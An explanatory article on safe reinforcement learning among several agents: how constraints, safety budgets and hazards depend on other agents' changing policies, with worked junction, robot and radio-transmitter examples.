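# Safety when an agent's risk depends on the changing policies of others

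## Agents, policies and safety constraints

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error and must avoid causing harm, ideally while they learn as well as afterwards. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car or a program that controls voltage on a power grid. Most of the theory was developed for a single agent in surroundings that follow fixed laws. But cars, drones and robots often share their space with other agents, and an action that is safe when the others behave one way can be dangerous when they behave another way, even if nothing physical has changed. If the others are also learning, their behaviour keeps changing, partly in response to the agent whose safety is in question.

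That agent is called the *ego agent*. An *opponent* is any other agent whose behaviour affects the ego agent, whether it is hostile, helpful or an unintentional obstacle. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" in the same broad sense.

### One agent with a safety budget

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in some *state* $s$, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and it picks an *action* $a$. The state then changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state.

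The aim of learning is a policy with a high expected *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step from now and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps from now.

Nothing in this keeps the agent out of trouble unless trouble happens to lower the reward. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, therefore adds a second tally. Each state and action also carries a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for coming too close to a person and 0 otherwise, and the expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with $c$ in place of $r$. The problem becomes

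$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the *safety budget*, the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. A designer with several worries can add several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes and may average at most 0.1 near passes with people per trip. The fast route, through a crowded hall, earns 10 points of reward and averages 0.3 near passes per trip. The slow route earns 4 points and has none. Always taking the fast route would exceed the limit, while always taking the slow route would earn less than the limit allows. Without discounting, the best policy is to choose the fast route at random with probability one third, which averages 6 points and exactly 0.1 near passes per trip. Altman's theory covers this case. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish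 and colleagues, 2026) reports that a finite constrained problem has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to randomise.

Many algorithms find such a policy by giving cost a weight $\lambda$ and training the agent on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. The delivery robot's two routes score equally when $\lambda$ is 20 points per near pass, since $10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 4$. With any lower weight, the robot does best by always taking the fast route, which exceeds the budget, and with any higher weight it does best by always taking the slow route. Kushwaha and colleagues warn more generally that a designer who simply subtracts a hand-picked penalty from the reward has no assurance that the trained policy will meet the constraint.

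### Limits on average cost, on failure and on every step

The delivery robot meets its budget but still comes too close to someone on some trips. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of limit the designer intended. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint, three of which matter here.

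The constrained MDP above limits *expected cost*, which suits harms that add up and average out, such as wear or delay. A limit on the *probability of failure* bounds the chance that something bad happens at any point during a run. A limit on *every time step* requires the cost to stay under a threshold at each moment, with probability 1. A typical use is limiting the torque in a robot's joint, because exceeding the motor's limit even once can ruin the hardware.

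The three constraints give different results for the robot. Its policy averages 0.1 near passes per trip, so it satisfies the limit on expected cost. It breaks a rule against any near pass at any step, because some trips do contain one. The average doesn't determine whether the policy satisfies a limit on probability, say at most 5 percent of trips with a near pass. If the average of 0.3 near passes on the fast route comes from a single near pass on 30 percent of fast trips, then 10 percent of all trips contain one and the policy fails. If it comes from six near passes on each of 5 percent of fast trips, then fewer than 2 percent of all trips are affected and the policy passes.

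The first two kinds of constraint are linked because the probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.05 on the expected number therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 5 percent. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and the clustered case shows why: with 0.1 expected near passes, the policy would breach the 0.05 budget although its true probability of a near pass is well under the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same guarantee into the cost. For a run of $T+1$ steps and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, each unsafe state costs $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe state costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. Summed over the run, this is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping the expected sum at or below zero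 keeps the failure probability at or below $\delta$, but the converse does not hold.

Discounting weakens the link between a cost budget and the probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a failure, so a discounted budget of 0.01 would allow a policy that fails at that step on 2.7 percent of runs. The 2026 analysis bounds how far the failure probability can exceed the budget. It shows that this excess vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that a designer can remove it by tightening the budget in advance.

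A cumulative limit can also apply to every run rather than to the average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A limit on average energy use would still allow the car to run out on some trips. Wachi and colleagues show that a cumulative limit on every run reduces to a limit on each step if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget. If the battery holds 10 units when full and the car has used 8, the next step can use at most 2.

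Stricter limits usually reduce reward. Methods for cumulative limits mostly aim for safety after learning has converged and only encourage it before then, while methods for limits on every step typically try to guarantee safety during training too. This difference in timing matters when several agents learn at once. Designers often enforce a limit on every step with a *safety filter*, or shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes another if the check fails.

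### Several agents

An MDP has only one decision-maker. As Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, other agents can only be part of the environment, so their behaviour has to be fixed. The *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, removes this restriction. All agents act at once, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. For safety, each agent also has its own cost. Littman studied zero-sum games, in which two agents have exactly opposed goals. In general, agents' interests may conflict, coincide or do some of each, as they do among drivers at a junction.

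Write $a$ for the ego agent's action, $b$ for the joint action of all its opponents and $\pi_{-}$ for the opponents' joint policy. If that policy stays fixed, the game collapses into a single-agent problem. The ego agent does not need to know what the opponents will do at a given moment, only how often they do it, and it can average over their actions:

$$P_{\text{ego}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_{-}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

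The same averaging gives the ego agent's expected reward and cost for each action. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway at the same time and the ego robot drives forward. It gets through if the other robot waits; otherwise both stop. If the other robot's policy is to wait 90 percent of the time, driving forward succeeds with probability 0.9, and the ego robot can treat the other robot exactly as it would treat a door that sometimes sticks. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues conclude that single-agent learning algorithms suffice when the opponents are not learning.

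Suppose the other robot switches to waiting half the time. The doorway, the state and the ego robot's action stay the same, but $P_{\text{ego}}$ changes from 0.9 to 0.5, so the ego robot has a different problem to solve. This is an example of *non-stationarity*, a change over time in the outcomes that an agent's actions produce, caused here by another agent changing its policy. The policy that was best before may no longer be best, or may no longer fit the safety budget. Proofs that a single-agent algorithm will converge or stay within a cost limit generally assume fixed transition probabilities, so they no longer apply when those probabilities change.

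Acting randomly or reacting to the past does not by itself make an agent non-stationary. A robot that waits 90 percent of the time behaves differently from one encounter to the next but follows one policy throughout. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate, the strategy tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This rule never changes, so an ego agent playing against it faces an ordinary MDP once it adds the last round's moves to its description of the state.

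In principle, a learning opponent also follows a fixed rule, namely its learning algorithm, which turns a history of observations into a policy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues base their classification of methods on such rules. But treating the opponent as part of a fixed environment would require a state that contains everything its learning depends on, which may be its whole history. The ego agent usually cannot observe all of that or learn from so large a state. To an agent that observes only the road and the other car, the environment's dynamics appear to keep changing while the other driver learns.

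### Failure events and hazards

Costs and constraints can apply to failure events or to hazards. A *failure event* is a harm, such as a collision, a fall or an overloaded power line. A *hazard* is a state or action that a designer, or the agent's own software, has marked as dangerous because it makes a failure event too likely. The safety budget sets how likely is too likely. Driving rules often mix the two. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common constraint for driverless cars, that the distance to other vehicles must never fall below a set margin. A car can break this rule without hurting anyone, so the short distance is a hazard, used as a proxy for the failure event, which is the collision.

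Consider a robot on a grid with one square of lava. The failure event is the robot's destruction, and the hazard is the square and any move onto it. This is a *fixed global hazard* because the designer can mark the square once and the mark stays correct for every robot, whatever the other robots do. Much of the literature on safe robots uses a similar idea, a set of unsafe states that the designer specifies before learning starts.

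If a moving car replaces the lava, the failure event is a collision and the dangerous squares move across the grid. A moving hazard can still correspond to a fixed set of unsafe states, as the lava does. If the car runs on a known track at a known speed, like a tram, the designer can include its position in the state and mark as unsafe every state in which the robot is on the track less than three seconds ahead of the car. But if a driver controls the car, whether three seconds is enough depends on the driver's policy.

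### Margins from past prediction errors

An ego agent that shares a road with a driver needs to predict where the car is going and estimate how far off the prediction might be. *Conformal prediction* uses a record of past errors to calculate an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. It works with any predictor, however crude, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows how to implement it in a few lines of code.

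Suppose the ego agent has a finished predictor of the other car's position one second ahead, and has tested it on 19 occasions not used to build it. Each test gives one error, the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions. If the 18th smallest error is 1.4 metres, a circle of radius 1.4 metres around the next prediction will contain the car with probability at least 90 percent.

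The guarantee follows from ranking the next error together with the 19 past errors. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, the next error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It is no larger than the 18th smallest past error whenever it ranks among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90 percent. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, with $n$ past errors and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ in the list sorted from smallest to largest, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 90 percent guarantee requires at least 9 past errors, and a 99 percent guarantee at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and no finite margin carries the guarantee.

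The guarantee holds even with a bad predictor, but large prediction errors widen the margin, which may then be safe but too wide to be useful. The 90 percent is an average over the past cases that happened to be recorded and over the next case, whatever it turns out to be. If a tenth of all encounters take place at junctions, a margin that covers 95 percent of the cars on open road and 45 percent of those at junctions still averages 90 percent. The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time, so an agent that relies on ten such margins in a row cannot claim 90 percent for all ten together.

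The counting argument requires the past and future cases to be *exchangeable*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines as every ordering of the sequence having the same probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck. The condition is weak by statistical standards because it assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, but it does require that the newest case was equally likely to appear anywhere in the record. If last week the driver began braking later, the old errors come from one policy and the next error from another, so the 18th smallest of the old errors reflects only how the driver used to behave.

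## Why a hazard may depend on what the others do

A collision is the same failure whoever is driving, but the states and actions that make it likely depend on how the drivers behave. A list of hazards drawn up in advance can therefore become wrong when drivers change their behaviour, even if the road, the cars and the definition of harm stay the same.

### A junction where the other driver may not yield

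Suppose a driverless car, the ego agent, reaches a junction as another car approaches from the side. The ego car can cross or wait. If it crosses, the other driver yields with probability $y$. If the driver does not yield, the cars collide with probability 0.1, since one of them usually manages to brake or swerve. Waiting carries no risk. The probability that a crossing ends in a collision is therefore

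$$0.1 \times (1 - y)$$

The designer sets a safety budget of 0.002, or one collision in 500 crossings. Crossing stays within this budget only if $y$ is at least 0.98. If the other driver yields 99 times out of 100, the risk is 0.001 and the ego car may cross. If $y$ falls to 0.90, the risk is 0.01, five times the budget. Crossing is now a hazard, although the road, the cars, their positions and speeds, and the definition of a collision have not changed.

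States can become hazards in the same way. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so once it is 10 metres from the junction it is committed to crossing. That state is harmless if $y$ is 0.99 but a hazard if $y$ is 0.90, because the risk of crossing then exceeds the car's budget.

A fixed list of hazards cannot handle this crossing well. If the crossing is on the list, the car waits needlessly for drivers who almost always yield. If it is not, the car takes five times the accepted risk with drivers who yield 90 percent of the time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that most methods fix their constraints at design time, and that such constraints can become unsafe or too conservative as conditions change.

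The rule "never take an action with a collision risk above 0.002" is fixed and correct for every value of $y$, but it does not list the unsafe actions. To identify them, the car has to know $y$, which is a fact about the other driver.

### Permitted policies

Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ for the joint policy of all the others. Agent $i$'s expected cost depends on both, so it has the form $C_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. If the agent's budget is $d_i$, its permitted policies are

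$$\Pi_i(\pi_{-i}) = \{\, \pi_i : C_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le d_i \,\}$$

A single agent in a fixed environment has one set of permitted policies, but in a Markov game that set depends on what the other agents do. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) define permitted policies this way in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* and call the constraints *coupled*. Their example is a junction, where nobody can tell whether one car's action causes a collision without knowing the other cars' actions.

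So far the budget has applied to each crossing. If the designer applies it to each encounter with another car instead, the ego car can cross in some encounters and wait in others, as the delivery robot mixed its two routes. If the car crosses in a fraction $p$ of encounters, its collision risk per encounter is $0.1 \times p \times (1-y)$, so $p$ can be at most the smaller of $0.02/(1-y)$ and 1.

| Probability $y$ that the other driver yields | Risk per crossing | Within a budget of 0.002 per crossing? | Largest share of encounters in which the car may cross, with a budget of 0.002 per encounter |
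|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.98 | 0.002 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | No | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | No | 20% |
| 0 | 0.100 | No | 2% |

In the last row, the other driver never yields, but the car may still cross once in 50 encounters because this budget limits only the average.

Testing an agent on its own does not show whether it is safe around others, because the permitted set depends on their policies. Suppose two cars both have the policy of always crossing. Tested against a driver who always yields, each has a collision risk of zero. When they meet each other, neither yields and the risk is 0.1, fifty times the budget. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that AI agents that write and run programs can likewise be unsafe as a group even if each is provably safe on its own.

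The ego agent may also be unable to work out its own permitted set. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) studies a learning problem in which each agent sees the states and its own actions, rewards and costs, but not the others' policies or actions. A car in that position can infer $y$ only from what happens when it crosses, and it may need many crossings to notice that $y$ has fallen.

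### Equilibrium under constraints

If each agent's permitted set depends on the others' policies, the agents' choices have to fit together. In an ordinary *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. A *constrained Nash equilibrium* adds two conditions: every agent meets its own constraints, and the only deviations that count are those that keep the deviating agent within its own constraints. Stated for agents that maximise a return $J_i$, a set of policies $\pi^*$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$,

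$$\pi_i^* \in \Pi_i(\pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{and} \quad J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\text{ for every } \pi_i \in \Pi_i(\pi_{-i}^*)$$

This definition follows the one Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues give in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, where players minimise a cost. Each player controls its own state and cannot see the others' states or actions, but its costs depend on everyone's states and actions. One application is wireless communication, where each transmitter chooses its power and a stronger signal interferes with the others.

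The junction has many such equilibria. Let the ego car cross without yielding in a fraction $p$ of encounters and the other driver in a fraction $q$, which is $1-y$. They choose independently, and the risk of a collision is $0.1 \times p \times q$ per encounter. Suppose that both want to cross without yielding as often as they can and that both have a risk budget of 0.002 per encounter. Then $pq$ can be at most 0.02, and every pair with $pq$ equal to 0.02 is an equilibrium, because neither driver can cross more often without exceeding the budget. The budget therefore does not determine which driver has to yield more often. In one equilibrium the ego car never yields and the other driver fails to yield in 2 percent of encounters. In another the roles are reversed, and in a third each driver fails to yield in about 14 percent of encounters.

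Mixing these two safe arrangements can be unsafe. If each driver independently follows the first arrangement half the time and the reversed one the other half, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.51 and the risk is 0.026, thirteen times the budget. A small game in Alatur and colleagues' work has the same structure. Two agents each choose between two actions and incur a cost of 1 if both choose the second, and the expected cost may not exceed one half. Either agent may choose the second action every time if the other does so at most half the time. If each independently chooses it three quarters of the time, halfway between those two cases, the expected cost is about 0.56, which exceeds the limit.

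Different budgets change the result further, with the more cautious agent ending up giving way. If the other driver accepts a risk of 0.01 per encounter and the ego car still accepts only 0.002, the only equilibrium is one in which the other driver always crosses and the ego car crosses in 2 percent of encounters. If the ego car crossed more often than that, either it would exceed its own budget or the other driver could cross more often and stay within the larger one. Kushwaha and colleagues raise a similar concern that reckless agents may leave a careful agent unable to guarantee its safety without giving up too much reward.

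Equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain from a deviation that respects its own constraints, so it does not protect an agent against every change in the others' behaviour. If the ego car always crosses and the other driver starts failing to yield 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, by mistake or while still learning, the ego car's risk rises to 0.01. Agents also have to reach an equilibrium before they can benefit from it, and Kushwaha and colleagues consider the algorithms for computing constrained equilibria poorly developed.

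### When no policy is permitted

In the junction example, the ego car can always wait. But suppose a lorry is following so closely that if the ego car stops, the lorry runs into it with probability 0.005. Waiting now exceeds the risk budget of 0.002. If $y$ is 0.99, the car can still cross at a risk of 0.001. If $y$ is 0.90, crossing has a risk of 0.01 and waiting a risk of 0.005, and any random mixture of the two has a risk in between. The permitted set is then empty, even though the ego car has done nothing wrong. It would have had a permitted policy if the other driver had yielded more often or the lorry driver had kept further back.

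Proofs that constrained equilibria exist usually rule this situation out by assumption. Altman and colleagues assume a *strong Slater condition*, which requires every player to have at least one policy that meets all of that player's constraints with some margin, whatever the others do. Waiting is such a policy in the original junction, but the ego car has none when the lorry is behind it.

With the other players' policies held fixed, each player faces an ordinary constrained MDP, and linear programming gives its best policies. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. A fixed-point theorem shows that one exists if the best responses vary regularly enough as the others' policies change, but without the Slater condition they may not. The proof also assumes that under any unchanging policy, each player's state eventually settles into a single recurring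 group of states.

An equilibrium may still exist when the condition fails. With the lorry behind, for example, it is an equilibrium for the ego car always to cross and the other driver always to yield, provided the other driver would gain nothing by going first. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the strong Slater condition as too demanding for robots that share constraints, and *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves existence for a class of games in which a player may sometimes have no feasible response. The proof instead requires that, on the boundary of the jointly feasible region, some direction of change relaxes all the binding constraints together. These results concern whether a safe arrangement exists, and do not give a permitted action to a car that is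 already in front of the lorry and facing a driver who yields 90 percent of the time.

*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi, 2026) proposes a solution for games in which permitted sets can be empty. It replaces each player's constraint with a penalty for breaking it, finds an equilibrium of the penalised game, and follows these equilibria as the penalty grows without limit. Under certain regularity conditions, each player in the resulting solution first minimises its penalty and only then maximises its payoff. If collision risk is the measure of violation, a car in front of the lorry would wait when $y$ is 0.90, because waiting carries a risk of 0.005 and crossing a risk of 0.01. It would cross when $y$ is 0.96, because the risk of crossing is then only 0.004. Both actions break the budget, and which is less dangerous still depends on the other driver.

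The method can also select a violation that the players could have avoided. In one of Reulke and colleagues' examples, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The first player must match the second's number if that number is at most one half, and otherwise has no permitted choice. If both players choose 0, they satisfy every constraint and are at an equilibrium, but the method does not produce this solution. In all but one of the solutions it does produce, the second player's number is above one half, so the first player has no permitted choice.

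### The case for fixed hazards

A designer who prefers fixed hazards can constrain the joint state, which includes the positions and speeds of all the agents, instead of marking individual squares or actions. One such constraint is a minimum distance between any two vehicles. The area it rules out moves with the vehicles, but the constraint is defined without reference to anyone's policy and is easy to check. *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (2026) uses an even simpler rule for junctions: the areas occupied by any two agents must never overlap.

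The overlap rule is correct for every policy because it describes the failure event itself. An agent has to act before the overlap happens, so it also needs to know which earlier states will lead to one. The others' policies do not matter for a static danger such as the lava square, and they matter little for a moving one over a short enough time. If an oncoming car may either hold its speed or brake at 7 metres per second squared, the driver's choice changes its position by only 3.5 centimetres after a tenth of a second, but by 3.5 metres after one second and about 14 metres after two. Physics is therefore almost enough to predict where the car will be in a tenth of a second, but predicting where it will be in two seconds also requires predicting what the driver will do.

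Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, tested short-horizon constraints on the joint state. In their simulation, three agents learned to reach separate targets on a plane without colliding. A neural network estimated how each possible action would affect each constraint one step later. A central safety filter then replaced the three proposed actions with the closest combination that met the constraints according to that estimate. With safe starting positions and no outside disturbances, the agents had no collisions in training or testing. The experiment had ten runs of 8,000 episodes each.

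This is good evidence that fixed constraints on the joint state can work while agents are still learning. But the filter corrected all three agents, so it never had to predict what an uncontrolled agent would do. A car at a public junction can correct only its own actions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the filter looks only one step ahead, agents that take only valid actions can still reach a state from which no available action is safe. A car 10 metres from the junction at 50 km/h may be in such a state even though every earlier step passed the check. The researchers therefore let the filter break a constraint at a high penalty when it could not satisfy all of them, so it always returns an action but no longer guarantees zero violations.

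A stronger version of the approach ensures that every agent always has a safe emergency manoeuvre available. In *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026), each agent has a safe set, a region it can stay inside while it carries out an emergency manoeuvre and comes to a safe resting state. Two agents cannot collide if their safe sets do not overlap and each agent stays inside its own. An agent observes a neighbour's state and uses it to calculate a region guaranteed to contain the neighbour's current safe set, so it does not need to know the neighbour's destination, plans or future control inputs.

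The calculation requires every agent to know the rule that every other agent uses to generate its region, and the guarantee depends on the neighbours staying inside their regions. Both conditions are reasonable for a fleet of warehouse robots from one company. At a junction with a human driver, the ego car can draw a region around the other car, but the driver has not agreed to stay in it. The scheme replaces knowledge of the others' policies with an assumption that restricts those policies. A designer can also hold the hazard constant by assuming that the other driver never yields, but then the ego car can never cross in front of an approaching car.

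### Adding the others' policies to the state

A designer can also add the others' policies to the state. If the state includes $y$ as well as positions and speeds, then crossing with $y$ below 0.98 is a fixed hazard, which is the same for every driver and never needs revising. In principle, the designer can make any policy-dependent hazard fixed by putting everything that determines the risk into the state. This is the strongest argument for fixed hazards, and it is mathematically correct, but it helps in practice only if the ego agent can observe or estimate what the designer has added.

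Sometimes the agent can observe enough about what another driver intends that it no longer needs $y$. Suppose that drivers who intend to yield start to slow down before the ego car has to decide, and that 99.5 percent of drivers who are slowing do yield. Crossing in front of a slowing car then has a risk of 0.0005. The rule "cross only if the other car is slowing" keeps the ego car within its budget with both considerate and aggressive drivers, because they differ in how often they slow down, but not in how often they yield once they are slowing. The rule can become unsafe if the connection between slowing and yielding changes. For example, if drivers begin to slow down only to look before driving on, and just 95 percent of slowing drivers yield, the risk rises to 0.005, which is over the budget.

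Hidden memory is harder to deal with. A driver might normally yield 99.5 percent of the time, but only 80 percent of the time just after someone else has cut them off. If 5 percent of encounters follow such an incident, the driver yields in about 98.5 percent of all encounters, and the average risk of 0.0015 is within the budget. After an incident, however, the risk is 0.02, ten times the budget. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ego agent facing tit-for-tat could add the last moves to its state because it had taken part in them. The ego car cannot do the same because it was not present when the other driver was cut off. The definition of the hazard, "crossing in front of a driver who has just been cut off", is correct and does not change, but the car cannot tell when it applies.

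A learning driver's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened before, so the state soon becomes too large. Even at a single junction where two drivers each either go or wait, one encounter has four possible outcomes. Ten encounters have more than a million possible histories, and the list of hazards would need to cover all of them.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, partly ease this difficulty. They prove that one class of games has a constrained equilibrium in which every player's policy depends only on the current state, and no player could do better within its constraints even by using the whole history. If the others follow such policies, the ego agent can ignore the past without doing worse. The result requires payoffs and the probabilities of the next state to be sums of separate contributions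 from each player. The junction does not meet this condition, because the risk of a collision depends on both cars' actions together. The result also describes agents at an equilibrium, and agents that are still learning may be far from one.

Even a complete history would not be enough to predict the hazard without the learning rule that turns that history into behaviour. Suppose the ego car waits for two drivers three times each. One concludes that driverless cars always give way and stops yielding to them, while the other carries on as before. Their histories with the ego car are identical, but only crossing in front of the first has become a hazard. The ego car cannot see this difference in advance, even though it helped to create it by waiting.

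## How risk changes when agents learn at the same time

At the junction, the ego car's risk rose when the other driver yielded less often. How much an agent's expected cost can change this way depends on how much the other agents change their policies and how long the consequences last.

### A bound on the change in cost

Suppose the ego agent keeps its policy fixed and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. With discount factor $\gamma$, its expected discounted cost lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The *total variation distance* between two policies in a given state is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. If a driver's probability of yielding falls from 99 percent to 98.9 percent, the distance is 0.001. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance, in any state, between the other agents' old and new joint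 policies.

If the other agents change their policy for one step and then return to the old one, the ego agent's cost from that step on is between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever actions they take. The new policy shifts at most $\varepsilon$ of probability between actions. Even if all of it moves from the action that leads to the lowest cost to the one that leads to the highest, the expected cost rises by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

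A permanent change is a series of such one-step changes. Let the others switch at step 0 only, then at steps 0 and 1, and so on. Extending the switch to step $t$ changes the total by at most $\gamma^t \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because costs at that step are discounted by $\gamma^t$. Adding up all the steps gives

$$|C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

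*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the same decomposition of a difference to bound how much an agent's cost can change when it updates its policy in a fixed environment. The argument works equally well when the ego agent's policy is fixed and the others' joint policy changes.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 10, out of a maximum of 100. The actual increase can be much smaller. If the others' actions affect only the cost of the current step, a change of 0.001 adds at most 0.001 per step, or 0.1 in total. When the harm is permanent, the increase can be close to the bound. Suppose the others never used to ram the ego agent but now do so with probability 0.001 at each step, and a rammed agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The ego agent's expected cost then rises from 0 to about 9.1, roughly ninety times the largest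 increase in the first case.

Under this bound, an ego agent with a budget of 5 and a measured cost of 4 is guaranteed to stay within its budget only if the others' policy changes by at most 0.0001 in every state. Ten successive updates of that size can change the policy by 0.001. If ten opponents act independently and each changes by 0.001, their joint policy can change by up to 0.01. The bound is then 100, which is uninformative because the cost can never exceed 100.

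### Two transmitters

The bound applies to an ego agent whose policy stays fixed. When several agents update at the same time, each can respond correctly to the others' previous policies and still exceed the risk limit.

Suppose two transmitters share a radio channel, which overloads whenever both transmit in the same time slot. They transmit independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the probability of an overload is $p_1 p_2$. Each transmitter's goal is to transmit as often as it can while keeping that probability at or below 0.04. At each update, a transmitter sets its own probability to 0.04 divided by the other's current probability, or to 1 if the result is larger than 1.

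Both agents start at 0.1, where the overload probability is 0.01. Each calculates that it can rise to 0.4 if the other stays at 0.1, because $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, which is the limit. If both rise, the overload probability is 0.16, four times the limit. Each then calculates that it must fall back to 0.1, and the cycle starts again.

| Round | $p_1, p_2$ when both update at once | Overload probability | $p_1, p_2$ when they take turns | Overload probability |
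|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.04 |

Every update in the cycle is safe against the other transmitter's old policy, but the overload probability averaged over the rounds is 0.085, more than twice the limit. When the transmitters take turns, the first raises its transmission probability to 0.4, and the second stays at 0.1, which is already the most it can use. The overload probability then settles at exactly the limit of 0.04, although the first transmits four times as often as the second. Some training algorithms for teams of agents update them in turn for this reason.

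A more cautious start makes the simultaneous version worse. If both transmitters start at 0.02, each calculates that it can transmit all the time and moves to 1. The channel then overloads in every slot, so both drop to 0.04, and then both return to 1.

Smaller steps help. If each transmitter moves only halfway to its calculated target, both go from 0.1 to 0.25, then to 0.205, and soon settle at 0.2, where the overload probability is 0.04. But they exceed the limit all the way from 0.25 down to 0.2, so the learning process converges but is unsafe along the way. If each moves a tenth of the way, they approach 0.2 from below and never exceed the limit, but they need nine rounds to reach 0.19.

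Two-step cycles also occur in other games where players move at the same time. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied *potential games*, in which all players in effect maximise the same function. They drew this function at random and had every player switch at once to its *best response*, the action that does best against what the others have just done. With two players and enough actions, play ends in a two-step cycle with high probability, and they bound the probability of this happening within 16 steps at 99 percent or more. The cycle lies between two equilibria, as it does for the transmitters, which alternate between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4). If only one transmitter moved, they would reach a constrained equilibrium at either (0.4, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.4).

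Agents that learn at the same time may be more likely to reach an equilibrium in larger groups. In simulations of random games with three or more players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous best responses reached an equilibrium with a probability that approached 1 as the number of actions grew. But players can still cycle in particular games with many players. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) describes players who propose to each neighbour how often to interact. Their proposals always converge if they revise them one at a time, but in one constructed case, simultaneous revisions repeat every two rounds.

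### Others that are still learning

The behaviour an ego agent faces can change because the other agents are still learning, because different agents have replaced them, or because the others are responding to how cautiously or boldly it acts. These causes can occur together, but they differ in whether the change is likely to stop.

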